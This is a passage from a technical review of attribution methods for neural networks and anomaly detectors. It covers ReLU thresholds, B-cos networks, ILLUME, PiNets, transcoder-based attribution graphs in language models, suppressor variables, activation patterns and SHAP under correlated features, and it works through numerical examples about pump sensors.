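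The test needs more than one pair of records, because a nonlinear encoder can pass on a single pair by accident. Suppose the encoder divides each of two features by their total, and r is (2, 2). With p = (4, 2) and q = (2, 4), both sides of the equation are 0.5 for the first feature, so the encoder passes. If q is (2, 6) instead, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is about 0.417, so the encoder fails. The pairs should also include extreme records, because clipping has no effect on ordinary ones.

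Categories and missing values need their own versions of the test, since adding two shop types gives a record that cannot exist. For a category, the test is whether switching from one shop type to another shifts the latent values by the same amounts in every record. Imputation can be tested by blanking out a known value and then varying the other features. If the effects of those features on the latent values differ from their effects in complete records, the filled value depends on them.

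### What a threshold does to an attribution

ReLU, a common threshold in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If an encoder computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) and both features are 2, the output is ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1.

Near this input the encoder behaves like a weighted sum with weights of 1, so the local contributions are 2 and 2, and the bias contributes −3. But resetting either feature to 0 makes the sum −1, which lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the first feature switched on adds 0 and the second adds 1, averaged over both orders. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 each, because the slope is 0 for the first three quarters of the path from (0, 0) and 1 for the last quarter.

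| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Output not accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local contributions | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The local weights correctly predict that lowering x₁ by 0.5 would lower the output by 0.5. They fail for large enough decreases because the output cannot fall below 0. The methods disagree because the baseline (0, 0) lies on the other side of the threshold. With a baseline of (1.5, 1.5), exactly at the threshold, every method in the table gives attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, with no remainder.

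### Networks that are linear for one input at a time

A ReLU network contains many such thresholds. For a given input, each one either passes a value on or replaces it with 0. If we hold that pattern fixed, the whole network reduces to a matrix and an offset. In *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) calculate this matrix and offset layer by layer. For example, a convolution becomes a large matrix of mostly zeros, and max pooling becomes a matrix that selects the largest entries. Multiplying the layers together gives F(x) = Wx + b, where W and b depend on the input.

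This formula reproduces the output exactly. In a ReLU network, W is also the gradient, and it stays the same until a change in the input flips one of the thresholds. The weak point is b, which no feature receives credit for. Li and colleagues tested how well each part classifies images on its own:

| Network and images | Wx alone | b alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet300, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.9% | 18.3% | 98.2% |
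| ResNet18, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet50, photographs (ImageNet) | 5.6% | 58.9% | 76.7% |

Each layer's bias passes through later layers, whose matrices depend on the input, so the offset varies with the image and can help classify it. In the larger networks, the offset contains most of the information behind the decision, but the attribution leaves it out. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the offset that batch normalisation adds after each convolution, and suggest training networks without batch normalisation.

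According to *B-cosification* (2024), removing the biases often leaves matrices that are still hard for people to interpret, and it can significantly reduce accuracy.

**B-cos networks.** *B-cos Networks* (2022) proposed replacing the linear units of a network with a unit whose output is

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵ·x,

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and B is a number that the developer chooses. If B is 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. If B is larger, the cosine shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. The unit is then already nonlinear, so the network does not need ReLU. It also has no bias, and as *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) explains, a single matrix W(x) therefore accounts for the whole output.

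*B-cos GNNs* (2026) argues that these weights mean more than those of a ReLU network, because a unit can produce a large output only when its weights match the input. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) applies the B-cos design to standard image architectures, and *B-cosification* converts existing networks by fine-tuning.

However, W(x) can give a weight of 0 to a feature that matters. Suppose a unit has B = 2, weights of (1, 0) and an input of (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the attribution assigns all of it to the first feature. Setting the second feature to 0 would raise the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. B-cos networks guarantee completeness when the baseline is all zeros, but their attributions may not predict the effect of replacing a feature.

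**ILLUME.** *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) uses an input-dependent encoder to explain tabular classifiers. In ILLUME, a neural network produces a matrix W(x) for each record x, and the latent values are W(x)x. A logistic regression with weights β then learns to imitate the classifier from these latent values, which gives the features weights W(x)ᵀβ. This is the formula for a linear score, except that W changes from record to record.

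Such a matrix is not unique. The product x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3), and weights of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1) all reproduce that value. The first pair credits everything to x₁, the second credits everything to x₂, and the third splits it equally. ILLUME narrows the choice with a training penalty on the difference between W(x) and the true slopes of the latent values. By the product rule, the slope of latent value r with respect to feature j is

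Wⱼᵣ + Σᵥ (∂Wᵥᵣ/∂xⱼ) xᵥ,

so the penalty discourages weights that change quickly from one record to the next. It cannot always succeed. The slopes of x₁x₂ at (2, 3) are 3 and 2, and multiplying them by the features gives 12, twice the correct value.

Piaggesi and colleagues compared ILLUME with a version that uses one fixed matrix. On synthetic classifiers with four features and known correct attributions, ILLUME's attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.59 to the correct ones, against 0.29 for the fixed matrix, 0.42 for LIME and 0.30 for SHAP. When 48 of 64 features were irrelevant, most of this advantage disappeared, and ILLUME scored 0.077, slightly below an ordinary logistic regression on the original features. On real data, ILLUME's attributions were much more consistent between similar records than those of the fixed matrix.

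ILLUME is still a post-hoc method, because its exact linear formula describes a model that imitates the classifier, not the classifier itself. When the two models disagree about a record, ILLUME substitutes the explanation for the nearest record to which both models give the label that the classifier gave the original, so a customer could receive an explanation calculated for someone else's payment.

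**PiNets.** *Aligned explanations in neural networks* defines explanatory alignment as the requirement that a model compute its output directly from its own attributions and from features that people can interpret. According to the paper, B-cos networks don't meet this requirement because their linear form appears only after all the layers are collapsed into one.

The paper's own design, the PiNet, calculates

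score = a + Σₖ πₖ(x) zₖ,

where a neural network computes the coefficients πₖ and the zₖ are interpretable features, which may be the same as the inputs. The paper calls the multiplication by zₖ a "second look", because the data enter the calculation twice. In a linear model, the coefficients would be the same for every input.

The first test used synthetic images of grey shapes. The task was to classify images by whether they contained a triangle, and the attributions were meant to cover the triangle's pixels. One PiNet used a simple layer to turn its internal values into coefficients. It classified the images accurately, but its attributions located the triangles barely better than chance. An exact formula therefore does not ensure that the coefficients highlight anything relevant.

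PiNets that preserved the layout of the image did much better. Their raw attributions outperformed those of Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to highlight image regions. When the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best cut-off for each method, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with extra techniques, such as averaging ten models. Showing a PiNet the correct pixels for 25 training images made its attributions nearly perfect. PiNets took about twice as long to train as the ordinary networks.

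A second test used satellite images of floods. A PiNet learned only from each image's number of flooded and dry pixels, while a comparison network learned from maps that marked every pixel. The PiNet's attributions found 80% of the water, against 90% for the comparison network. The overlap between predicted and actual water, as a share of their combined area, was 0.256 for the PiNet and 0.332 for the comparison network. This is a good result given how little information the PiNet had to learn from. However, the test used a variant that replaces every zₖ with 1, so the prediction was the sum of the attribution map.

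A PiNet's contributions are guaranteed to add up to the score, apart from the constant a, but they do not show where the coefficients come from. If a payment's hour of day is average, its standardised value is 0, so the hour contributes 0 even if the network uses it to set the coefficient on the amount. The paper illustrates this problem with a cat beside a litter box, where the attributions might highlight the cat although the network relied on the litter box to produce them. It proposes keeping only the highlighted parts of the input, running the model again and checking whether the explanation and the prediction change.

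### Tracing activations in language models

A linear probe's output can be attributed exactly to the language model's activations but not to the words of the text, because each activation already combines information from several words in a way that depends on the text.

To trace activations further back, researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of latent values, most of them 0 for any given text, and reconstructs the activations from that list. This literature calls the latent values "features". A transcoder has a similar form but learns to imitate an MLP layer, a nonlinear layer that processes each position in the text separately. In both, the encoder typically computes each latent value by taking a weighted sum and applying a threshold such as ReLU.

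Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show how the contribution of one transcoder's latent value to a later transcoder's latent value splits into two factors:

contribution = activation of the earlier value × (its decoder vector · the later value's encoder vector).

The earlier feature's activation depends on the text, but the dot product of the two vectors is fixed after training. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5, and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5. Without a transcoder, the path through an MLP layer has no fixed weight, because the layer's slopes change with the text.

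These contributions add up to the later value before thresholding. If one input contributes 1.5 and everything else contributes a total of −2, the sum is −0.5, so the later value is 0 after thresholding and a list of active values would not include it.

Dunefsky and colleagues use a similar product to connect a latent value directly to the vocabulary. They multiply its encoder vector by the vector the model stores for each token (a word or piece of a word). For one latent value in the small language model GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. This calculation covers only the direct path from a token. It leaves out the information that attention moves between positions, using weights that depend on the text.

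**Attribution graphs.** In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended this approach to whole models. They replace the MLP layers with transcoders that can each write to several later layers. For each text, they record the attention weights and the number each normalisation step divides by, then hold both constant. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold applied to each latent value, so each value before its threshold is an exact sum of contributions. An attribution graph shows these contributions as connections between tokens, latent values and the predicted next token.

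An attribution graph computed with attention frozen does not show why the model attended to one word and not another. In one example, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but not to the fact that 1945 was correct.

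Freezing the normalisation has a less obvious drawback, which is that it removes an interaction between latent values. In the original model, increasing one value also changes the number that the others are divided by, so it can weaken their effects. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of changing latent values in the frozen version and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They suspect that the missing normalisation explains much of the difference in the size of the effects. The graphs were better at estimating which latent values affect each other, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's estimates and the effects of switching values off. They are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test on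 the original model.

The transcoders leave two further gaps in the graphs. When a request to write malware was garbled, the graph showed almost only error terms for the garbled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused. By default, the graphs also omit latent values of 0, although a value of 0 can be the reason for an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latent values associated with being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them.

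*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains part of what freezing attention leaves out. Before a final normalisation, the attention between two positions is a sum of products, each involving a latent value at one position and a latent value at the other. Listing the largest products shows which pairs of latent values contributed most to the attention. In the multiple-choice question, an important pair involved a latent value for "correct answer" at the position of the correct option, 1945. Suppressing it there and adding it to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

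The final normalisation is still a problem because it makes positions compete for attention. Explaining why the model attended to one position may require explaining why it ignored the others, and the method cannot automatically find the important reasons. Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders to keep track of individual attention heads. This made the paths through the MLP layers nonlinear again. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) have since proposed another method, ACC++, for explaining why attention heads attend where they do, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

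For images, *FaCT* (2025) builds a B-cos network with sparse autoencoders inside it, so it needs no separate replacement layers. The autoencoders' encoders have no biases and keep only the largest latent values, so each value can be traced back to the pixels through one matrix. Calculating that matrix still involves holding the cosines constant, much as attention is held constant in an attribution graph.

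### What a strictly linear encoder costs

Developers could avoid most of these complications by keeping the encoder linear. To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Pottier and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder on eight datasets. The datasets were two curves and two curved sheets in three dimensions, simulations of a bending beam and a paperclip, handwritten digits, and video frames from a camera turning around an office. The table gives reconstruction errors, scaled so that the largest error on each dataset, across all sizes tested, is 1,000.

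| Dataset | Latent values | Both parts nonlinear | Only encoder linear | Only decoder linear | Both parts linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 1 | 50 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Knot | 2 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 445 | 445 |
| S-curve | 2 | 10 | 101 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Swiss roll | 2 | 114 | 206 | 1,000 | 991 |
| Beam | 2 | 15 | 2.6 | 26 | 26 |
| Paperclip | 8 | 16 | 12 | 71 | 71 |
| Digits | 8 | 340 | 407 | 602 | 602 |
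| Office | 2 | 73 | 56 | 809 | 806 |

Making only the encoder linear usually raised the error only slightly, and on four of the datasets at these sizes it reduced the error. A nonlinear encoder can represent any linear one, so it must have done worse on those four because it was difficult to train. Pottier and colleagues did not tune the models for each dataset. Making the decoder linear raised the error much more, because a linear decoder can only produce points on a flat surface.

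A linear encoder fails when it gives different data points the same latent values. One latent value is enough for the helix because it climbs steadily, so each point has its own height. The Swiss roll is a rolled-up sheet, and any linear map from three dimensions to two makes some of its layers overlap. No decoder can then recover which layer a point in the overlap came from. If some linear map is injective on the data, meaning that it gives different points different latent values, a linear encoder with a sufficiently flexible decoder can in principle reconstruct the data perfectly.

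Adding latent values often helps. With 64 latent values instead of 8, the fully nonlinear autoencoder had an error of 50.2 on the digits, and the one with a linear encoder had an error of 50.6.

Overlaps also matter for anomaly detection. The pump's encoder takes three features but outputs only two latent values, and it maps a reading of (5, 5, −5) to the same z as the average reading, (0, 0, 0). If such a high load is dangerous, no scoring step can detect it from z, and no attribution will reveal it. Lu and colleagues' detector can avoid this on smaller tables, where it uses as many latent values as there are features.

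The autoencoders that did well had nonlinear decoders, so W alone would not explain a reconstruction-error score. Making both the encoder and decoder linear would allow an exact attribution, but the reconstructions were much worse on most of the datasets. The detector would not necessarily be worse, since a model that reconstructs anomalies poorly may be better at detecting them.

Where a linear encoder loses too much information, developers can keep a nonlinear one and explain it post hoc. *MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for methods such as t-SNE, which places similar records close together on a plane but gives no formula for placing new ones. It trains a neural network to reproduce the positions, then applies integrated gradients or a similar method to it. In a study of immune cells, the genes with the highest attributions for B cells included CD79B and MS4A1, which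 biologists already use to identify those cells.

Jung and colleagues warn that the network may reproduce the original method's positions without using the features in the same way. Developers whose encoder is already a neural network avoid this problem because they can apply integrated gradients directly to the encoder and scoring step together.

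## Correlated features and weights on features that carry no signal

Even when the contributions to a linear score are exact, a feature with a large contribution may carry no information about what the model is meant to detect. The model uses such a feature, called a suppressor, to cancel noise in the features correlated with it.

### Why a model gives weight to a suppressor

Suppose an engineer wants to detect a worn bearing in the pump. A vibration sensor on the pump picks up the vibration of the bearing, s, together with the vibration of other machines in the building, d. A second sensor, on the wall, picks up only d. The readings are

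x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Subtracting the wall sensor's reading from the pump sensor's gives s exactly, so the best weights are 1 for the pump sensor and −1 for the wall sensor. If s is 1 and d is 3, the sensors read 4 and 3, the score is 1, and the contributions are 4 and −3. The wall sensor's contribution is three quarters the size of the pump sensor's, although its reading doesn't depend on the bearing's condition. The wall sensor is a suppressor, like the patient's age in the blood pressure example. If louder machines nearby raised d to 30, the contributions would be 31 and −30, and the score would still be 1.

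Suppressors are likely in encoders that detect broken relationships between features. The pump's first latent value was temperature minus pressure. If a fault raises the pump's temperature by the same amount at any pressure, pressure is a suppressor in that latent value.

You cannot tell from the weights which feature is the suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels of a simulated brain recording. The first correlates at 0.83 with the mental state to be classified, and the second at only 0.04. The best combination of the two correlates at 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Both weights are positive because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the channels cancels it.

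Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a formula for the suppressor's weight. In their model, the target is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is the target plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of c. The best guess of the first feature's noise is then (cσ₁/σ₂)x₂, and the best classifier subtracts this guess from x₁. The ratio of the weights is therefore

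w₂/w₁ = −cσ₁/σ₂.

With c = 0.8, σ₁² = 0.8 and σ₂² = 0.5, the ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature. With c = −0.8, σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 0.15, it is about twice as large as the informative feature's. The suppressor's weight is 0 only if the noises are uncorrelated.

### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues then worked out what common explanation methods do with this classifier:

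| Method | What it measures | Attribution to the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Slope of the score | Not 0 |
| Integrated gradients, SHAP | Share of the score | Not 0 |
| Partial dependence plot | Average score after setting the feature to one value in every record | Not 0 |
| Pixel flipping, permutation importance | Increase in error after removing or shuffling the feature | Not 0 |
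| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that alters the decision | Not 0 |
| M-plot, FIRM | Average score among records that already have a given value | 0 |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with the score | 0 |

(The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared features. For a linear model it should be the weight times the deviation from the baseline, which is also nonzero unless the feature is at its baseline.)

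The counterfactual explanation can give odd results. For readings of 4 and 3, the smallest change that brings the score to 0 is to lower the pump sensor's reading by 0.5 and raise the wall sensor's by 0.5. An engineer who took this literally would try to make the building vibrate more.

Researchers often use pixel flipping to test other explanations. The result shows how such a test scores attributions that credit a suppressor higher than those that give it 0. With the values that gave a ratio of −1.01, and weights scaled to a length of 1, the mean squared error is 0.23. It rises to 1.25 without the informative feature and to 0.48 without the suppressor.

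*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* measured the effect on 100 sets of small synthetic images. A signal that depended on the class appeared in the two left corners, and a distractor appeared in the two upper corners. The study trained linear classifiers and scored how well each method ranked the signal's pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a strong signal, activation patterns scored close to 1, while the median for LIME and permutation importance was only about 0.6. Some methods gave more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

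One possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of doing this. On the two-feature classifier, four of them left the suppressor with a nonzero weight. The exception was partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict. In the vibration example, this turns the pump sensor's reading into x₁ − x₂ = s, which is enough for the prediction. But the subtraction now happens in the preprocessing, so a change in the wall sensor's reading would still change the score.

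Partial regression also loses its advantage when there are more features. In an experiment on images, it was one of the two least effective methods, while three others made explanations nearly as accurate as they were on images with uncorrelated backgrounds. Clark and colleagues conclude that removing correlations can help but offers no fundamental protection.

### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose leaving the model as it is and converting its weights into those of a forward model. In their terms, an encoder is a backward model, because it calculates a signal from the measurements. A forward model describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement, which is what a researcher looking for the signal's source wants to know.

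The conversion is a regression of the features on the latent values. With all variables measured from their means, write

x = Az + ε,

where A says how strongly each latent value appears in each feature, and ε is whatever remains. Choose A so that ε is uncorrelated with z. Multiplying both sides by zᵀ and averaging over the data gives Cov(x, z) = AΣz, where Σz is the covariance matrix of the latent values. Since z = Wx, Cov(x, z) is also equal to ΣxWᵀ, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the features. Therefore

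A = ΣxWᵀΣz⁻¹.

Haufe and colleagues write this as A = ΣxWΣs⁻¹, because they call the latent values s and put each latent's weights in a column of W instead of a row. Each column of A is an activation pattern.

For the vibration sensors, suppose s and d are independent, each with variance 1. Then Σx has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the pump sensor and 1 − 1 = 0 for the wall sensor. Dividing by the score's variance, which is 1, gives the activation pattern (1, 0). The wall sensor gets 0 whatever the variances are, because d is unrelated to s. In the brain recording, the same calculation turns weights in the ratio 1 to 2 into a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

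The pattern also splits the readings of 4 and 3 into (1, 0) from the bearing and (3, 3) from the building.

If the model cancels the noise imperfectly, the suppressor's entry is not 0. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the score is s + 0.5d and the pattern is (1.2, 0.4). The 0.4 is correct, because the building's vibration now affects the score and the wall sensor measures that vibration.

An activation pattern describes a whole dataset, so it cannot explain why today's score is higher than yesterday's. The pattern is (1, 0) whichever two readings are compared.

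It also depends on a good estimate of the covariances. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for the building's vibration and 1 for the bearing's, and the engineer has 100 records. The estimated covariance between the wall sensor and the score then has a standard error of 10 × 1/√100 = 1, as large as the pump sensor's true entry. With 100 features, Σx has 5,050 distinct entries to estimate.

If an anomaly detector's training records contain only new bearings, s is always 0, so the score is also always 0 and the formula has no solution. In practice the score would vary a little, but the pattern would then describe the sensors' noise rather than what a worn bearing looks like.

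The pattern should also be calculated from the latent values or a linear score, not from a squared-length score. If the data are symmetric around their mean, high and low values of a feature raise a squared-length score equally, so its covariance with every feature is 0. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make the general point that single-feature measures miss interactions. For example, if an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, neither switch alone is associated with the alarm.

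Finally, the pattern does not predict how the score changes when a feature changes. The wall sensor has an entry of 0, but raising its reading by 1 lowers the score by 1. A feature with a weight of 0 can also have a large entry. If a third sensor picked up the bearing's vibration and had a weight of 0, its covariance with the score would still be positive.

*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts the weights of a brain decoder into a pattern in this way but keeps only the absolute values, because the signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

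### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to single inputs and nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

1. Approximate the model near the input with a linear one, using LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient. Call its weights w.
2. Take the training records and give more weight to those closer to the input.
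3. Calculate the linear model's output, w·x, for each record.
4. Regress each feature on these outputs. The attributions are Cov(x, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ), where λ is a small number that stabilises the result when there are few records nearby.

The PatternLocal example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The target is the sign of s₁s₂, which does not depend on d, so x₃ is a suppressor. A model can use x₃ to cancel d and recover s₁s₂ as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The product's partial derivatives with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is −1, these equal −1, 2 and 3, so a gradient explanation ranks the suppressor first. PatternLocal's attributions are proportional to −1, 2 and 0.

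That 0 comes from the covariances of the whole dataset, so it is exact only if the neighbourhood is very wide, because giving more weight to nearby records changes the covariances. If s₁, s₂ and d are standard normal and the weighting is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the attributions are proportional to −0.25, 0.75 and 0.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the attributions approach the gradient again. A user therefore has to choose between describing the model near the input and removing the suppressor.

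Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 synthetic images in which the class determines the shape, sign or position of small block figures. In curves plotted over different signal strengths, PatternLocal was clearly better than the other explanation methods on the two nonlinear tasks. But when the figures could move and rotate on a correlated background, it was no better than simple edge detectors, which do not use the model. When the share of correlated noise was increased, every other method became less accurate, while PatternLocal's accuracy stayed stable.

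They also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows two errors, and lower is better for both. The distance error measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, and the outside share is the proportion of the attribution that lies outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance error, all regions | Outside share, all regions | Distance error, top regions | Outside share, top regions |
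|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal had the lowest distance error only when Gjølbye and colleagues kept just regions with importance above 0.9. Even then, 83% of its attribution lay outside the lesions, and integrated gradients did better on that measure, though its results varied widely. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong. The researchers also tuned each method's settings on images with known answers, which most users do not have.

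In principle, PatternLocal could explain a detector with a linear encoder and a nonlinear scoring step, using the gradient of the whole score as w. But the method relies on training records near the one being explained, and an anomaly has few of these.

### The same conflict within SHAP

SHAP can replace absent features independently or use the values expected given the known ones (conditioning). With correlated features, the choice changes the result.

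Suppose the score is x₁, both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 2. With independent replacement, x₁ adds 2 whenever it switches to its actual value and x₂ adds nothing, so the SHAP values are 2 and 0. With conditioning, knowing that x₂ is 2 raises the expected value of x₁ from 0 to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1.6 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.4. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 and x₂ adds 0. The SHAP values are the averages over these two orders, 1.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, although the score does not depend on x₂.

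Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent replacement is right. They distinguish an object's properties in the world from the numbers entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, however the properties affect one another. To find the effect of one number, an analyst should therefore set it and leave the others distributed as usual. Setting x₂ to 2 by hand does not make a higher x₁ more likely. Conditioning on x₂ mixes its effect with the effects of features correlated with it.

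Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley values are guaranteed to be 0 only for a feature that has no effect on the function that assigns a value to each group of features. With conditioning, x₂ affects that function even though it does not affect the model, so the 0.8 does not contradict the guarantee. They also warn against "improving" SHAP software by replacing its independent approximation with better estimates of the conditional values.

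Another drawback of conditioning is that the attribution to the only feature the model uses depends on how many redundant columns the table has. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, each would get an attribution of 1, and if the table contained a second copy, each of the three would get 2/3.

The case for conditioning is that replacing features independently can produce unrealistic inputs. When x₁ is 2, x₂ has a mean of about 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so resetting x₂ to 0 puts it 2.7 standard deviations below its mean. This matters for a flexible model but not for a linear score. Chen and colleagues accept either approach, depending on whether the question is about the model or the data.

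However, suppressors can still have nonzero conditional SHAP values. Suppose the bearing's and the building's vibrations are both standard normal. If the engineer knows only that the pump sensor reads 4, the best guess for s is 2. If the engineer also knows that the wall sensor reads 3, the best guess is 1. Given only the wall sensor's reading, it is 0. The conditional SHAP values are therefore 1.5 for the pump sensor and −0.5 for the wall sensor. If the standard deviation of the building's vibration were 3 instead of 1, they would be 0.7 and 0.3, so even the sign of the wall sensor's attribution depends on how much the building's vibration usually varies.

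Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a blood test for diabetes. High glucose can come from diabetes or from a large breakfast, and in their model breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. In their example, the probability of diabetes given only a glucose reading of 150 is 92%. If the doctor also learns that the patient ate 100 units of carbohydrate, against an average of 60, the probability falls to 57%. Breakfast gets a SHAP value of −18 percentage points, which a reader could take to mean that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

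The proposed remedy, cc-Shapley, calculates a feature's importance with the other features set by hand instead of observed. A glucose value set by hand carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets 0. But the method requires a causal diagram of the features and the target, and it does not satisfy completeness. In this example, glucose gets 59 percentage points, whereas the probability is only 42 points above the average of 15%.

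### When to report the suppressor

One argument for using the weights is that the model does use the suppressor, so any account of the model must include it. If the wall sensor fails and reads 0, the score jumps from 1 to 4, exactly as the sensor's contribution of −3 predicts. An engineer who had seen only the activation pattern might remove the wall sensor to save money and then get an alarm whenever another machine starts.

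This reply is correct, but it justifies using the weights only to describe the model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* requires an important feature to be associated with the target because people assume such an association when they hear that a feature is important. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who must remove brain tissue without damaging a function. A surgeon who relied on large weights could cut in the wrong place. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs to decode accurately, but its weights need not show where the signal comes from.

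*Feature salience* (2026) lists scientific discovery and advice on changing an outcome among the purposes for which crediting suppressors is misleading. In the case of advice, changing a suppressor does change the model's decision, but not the actual outcome the model is meant to predict. The paper also discusses watermarks on images. A watermark that acts only as a suppressor may get a high attribution even though the model has not learned to use it as a shortcut. A developer would still want to know about it, because the model may do worse on images without the watermark.

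For a linear model, the simplest solution is to report the weights and the activation pattern together:

| Weight | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Not 0 | Not 0 | The model uses the feature, and the feature varies with the score |
| Not 0 | Near 0 | The feature is probably a suppressor |
| 0 | Not 0 | The model ignores the feature, but it is correlated with features that the model uses |
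| 0 | Near 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the score, at least on its own |

The two lists serve different purposes, so averaging them would make no sense. Neither is designed to find a faulty sensor, a task in which correlations cause a separate problem, smearing.

### Unstable weights

When two features are nearly identical, even the description of the model can change each time someone fits it. Suppose two thermometers measure the same pump, and a linear model should predict twice the true temperature. The engineer fits it to four records, then repeats the measurements of the target and fits it again. The true temperature is 1 in the first two records and −1 in the others, and each target value is wrong by 0.1:

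| Thermometer A | Thermometer B | Target, first fit | Target, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| −0.95 | −1.05 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| −1.05 | −0.95 | −2.1 | −1.9 |

The first target is exactly twice thermometer A and the second is exactly twice thermometer B, so the fitted weights on A and B are 2 and 0 in the first model and 0 and 2 in the second. When both thermometers read 1, both models predict 2, but the attribution is entirely to A in the first model and entirely to B in the second. An engineer who compared the attributions might wrongly conclude that something about the pump had changed.

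For two features with correlation ρ, the variance of each fitted weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. This factor is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 100 at the thermometers' correlation of 0.995.

Each thermometer's covariance with the model's output barely changes between the two fits. The covariances are 2.005 and 1.995 in the first fit, and 1.995 and 2.005 in the second. The activation pattern therefore shows in both fits that the thermometers carry the same information.

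An L2 penalty also helps, because it is smaller when similar features share the weight. Adding 0.2 times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error changes the first fit's weights from 2 and 0 to about 1.07 and 0.88. The second fit's weights are the same two numbers in reverse order. The drawback is that predictions shrink slightly towards 0.

If the model can't be changed, the engineer can add the contributions of the pump's two thermometers and report the sum, which is 2 in both fits. A single contribution labeled "temperature" is probably more useful than one for each thermometer.

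## Correlated features and the search for a faulty sensor

Engineers at chemical plants have used linear encoders to trace anomaly scores back to sensors since the early 1990s, probably longer than those in any other field. They need attributions that meet the fault isolation standard, under which the failed sensor should have the largest attribution. Sensors in a plant are strongly correlated, and engineers have found that attributions can add up exactly to the score even when the largest one belongs to a healthy sensor.

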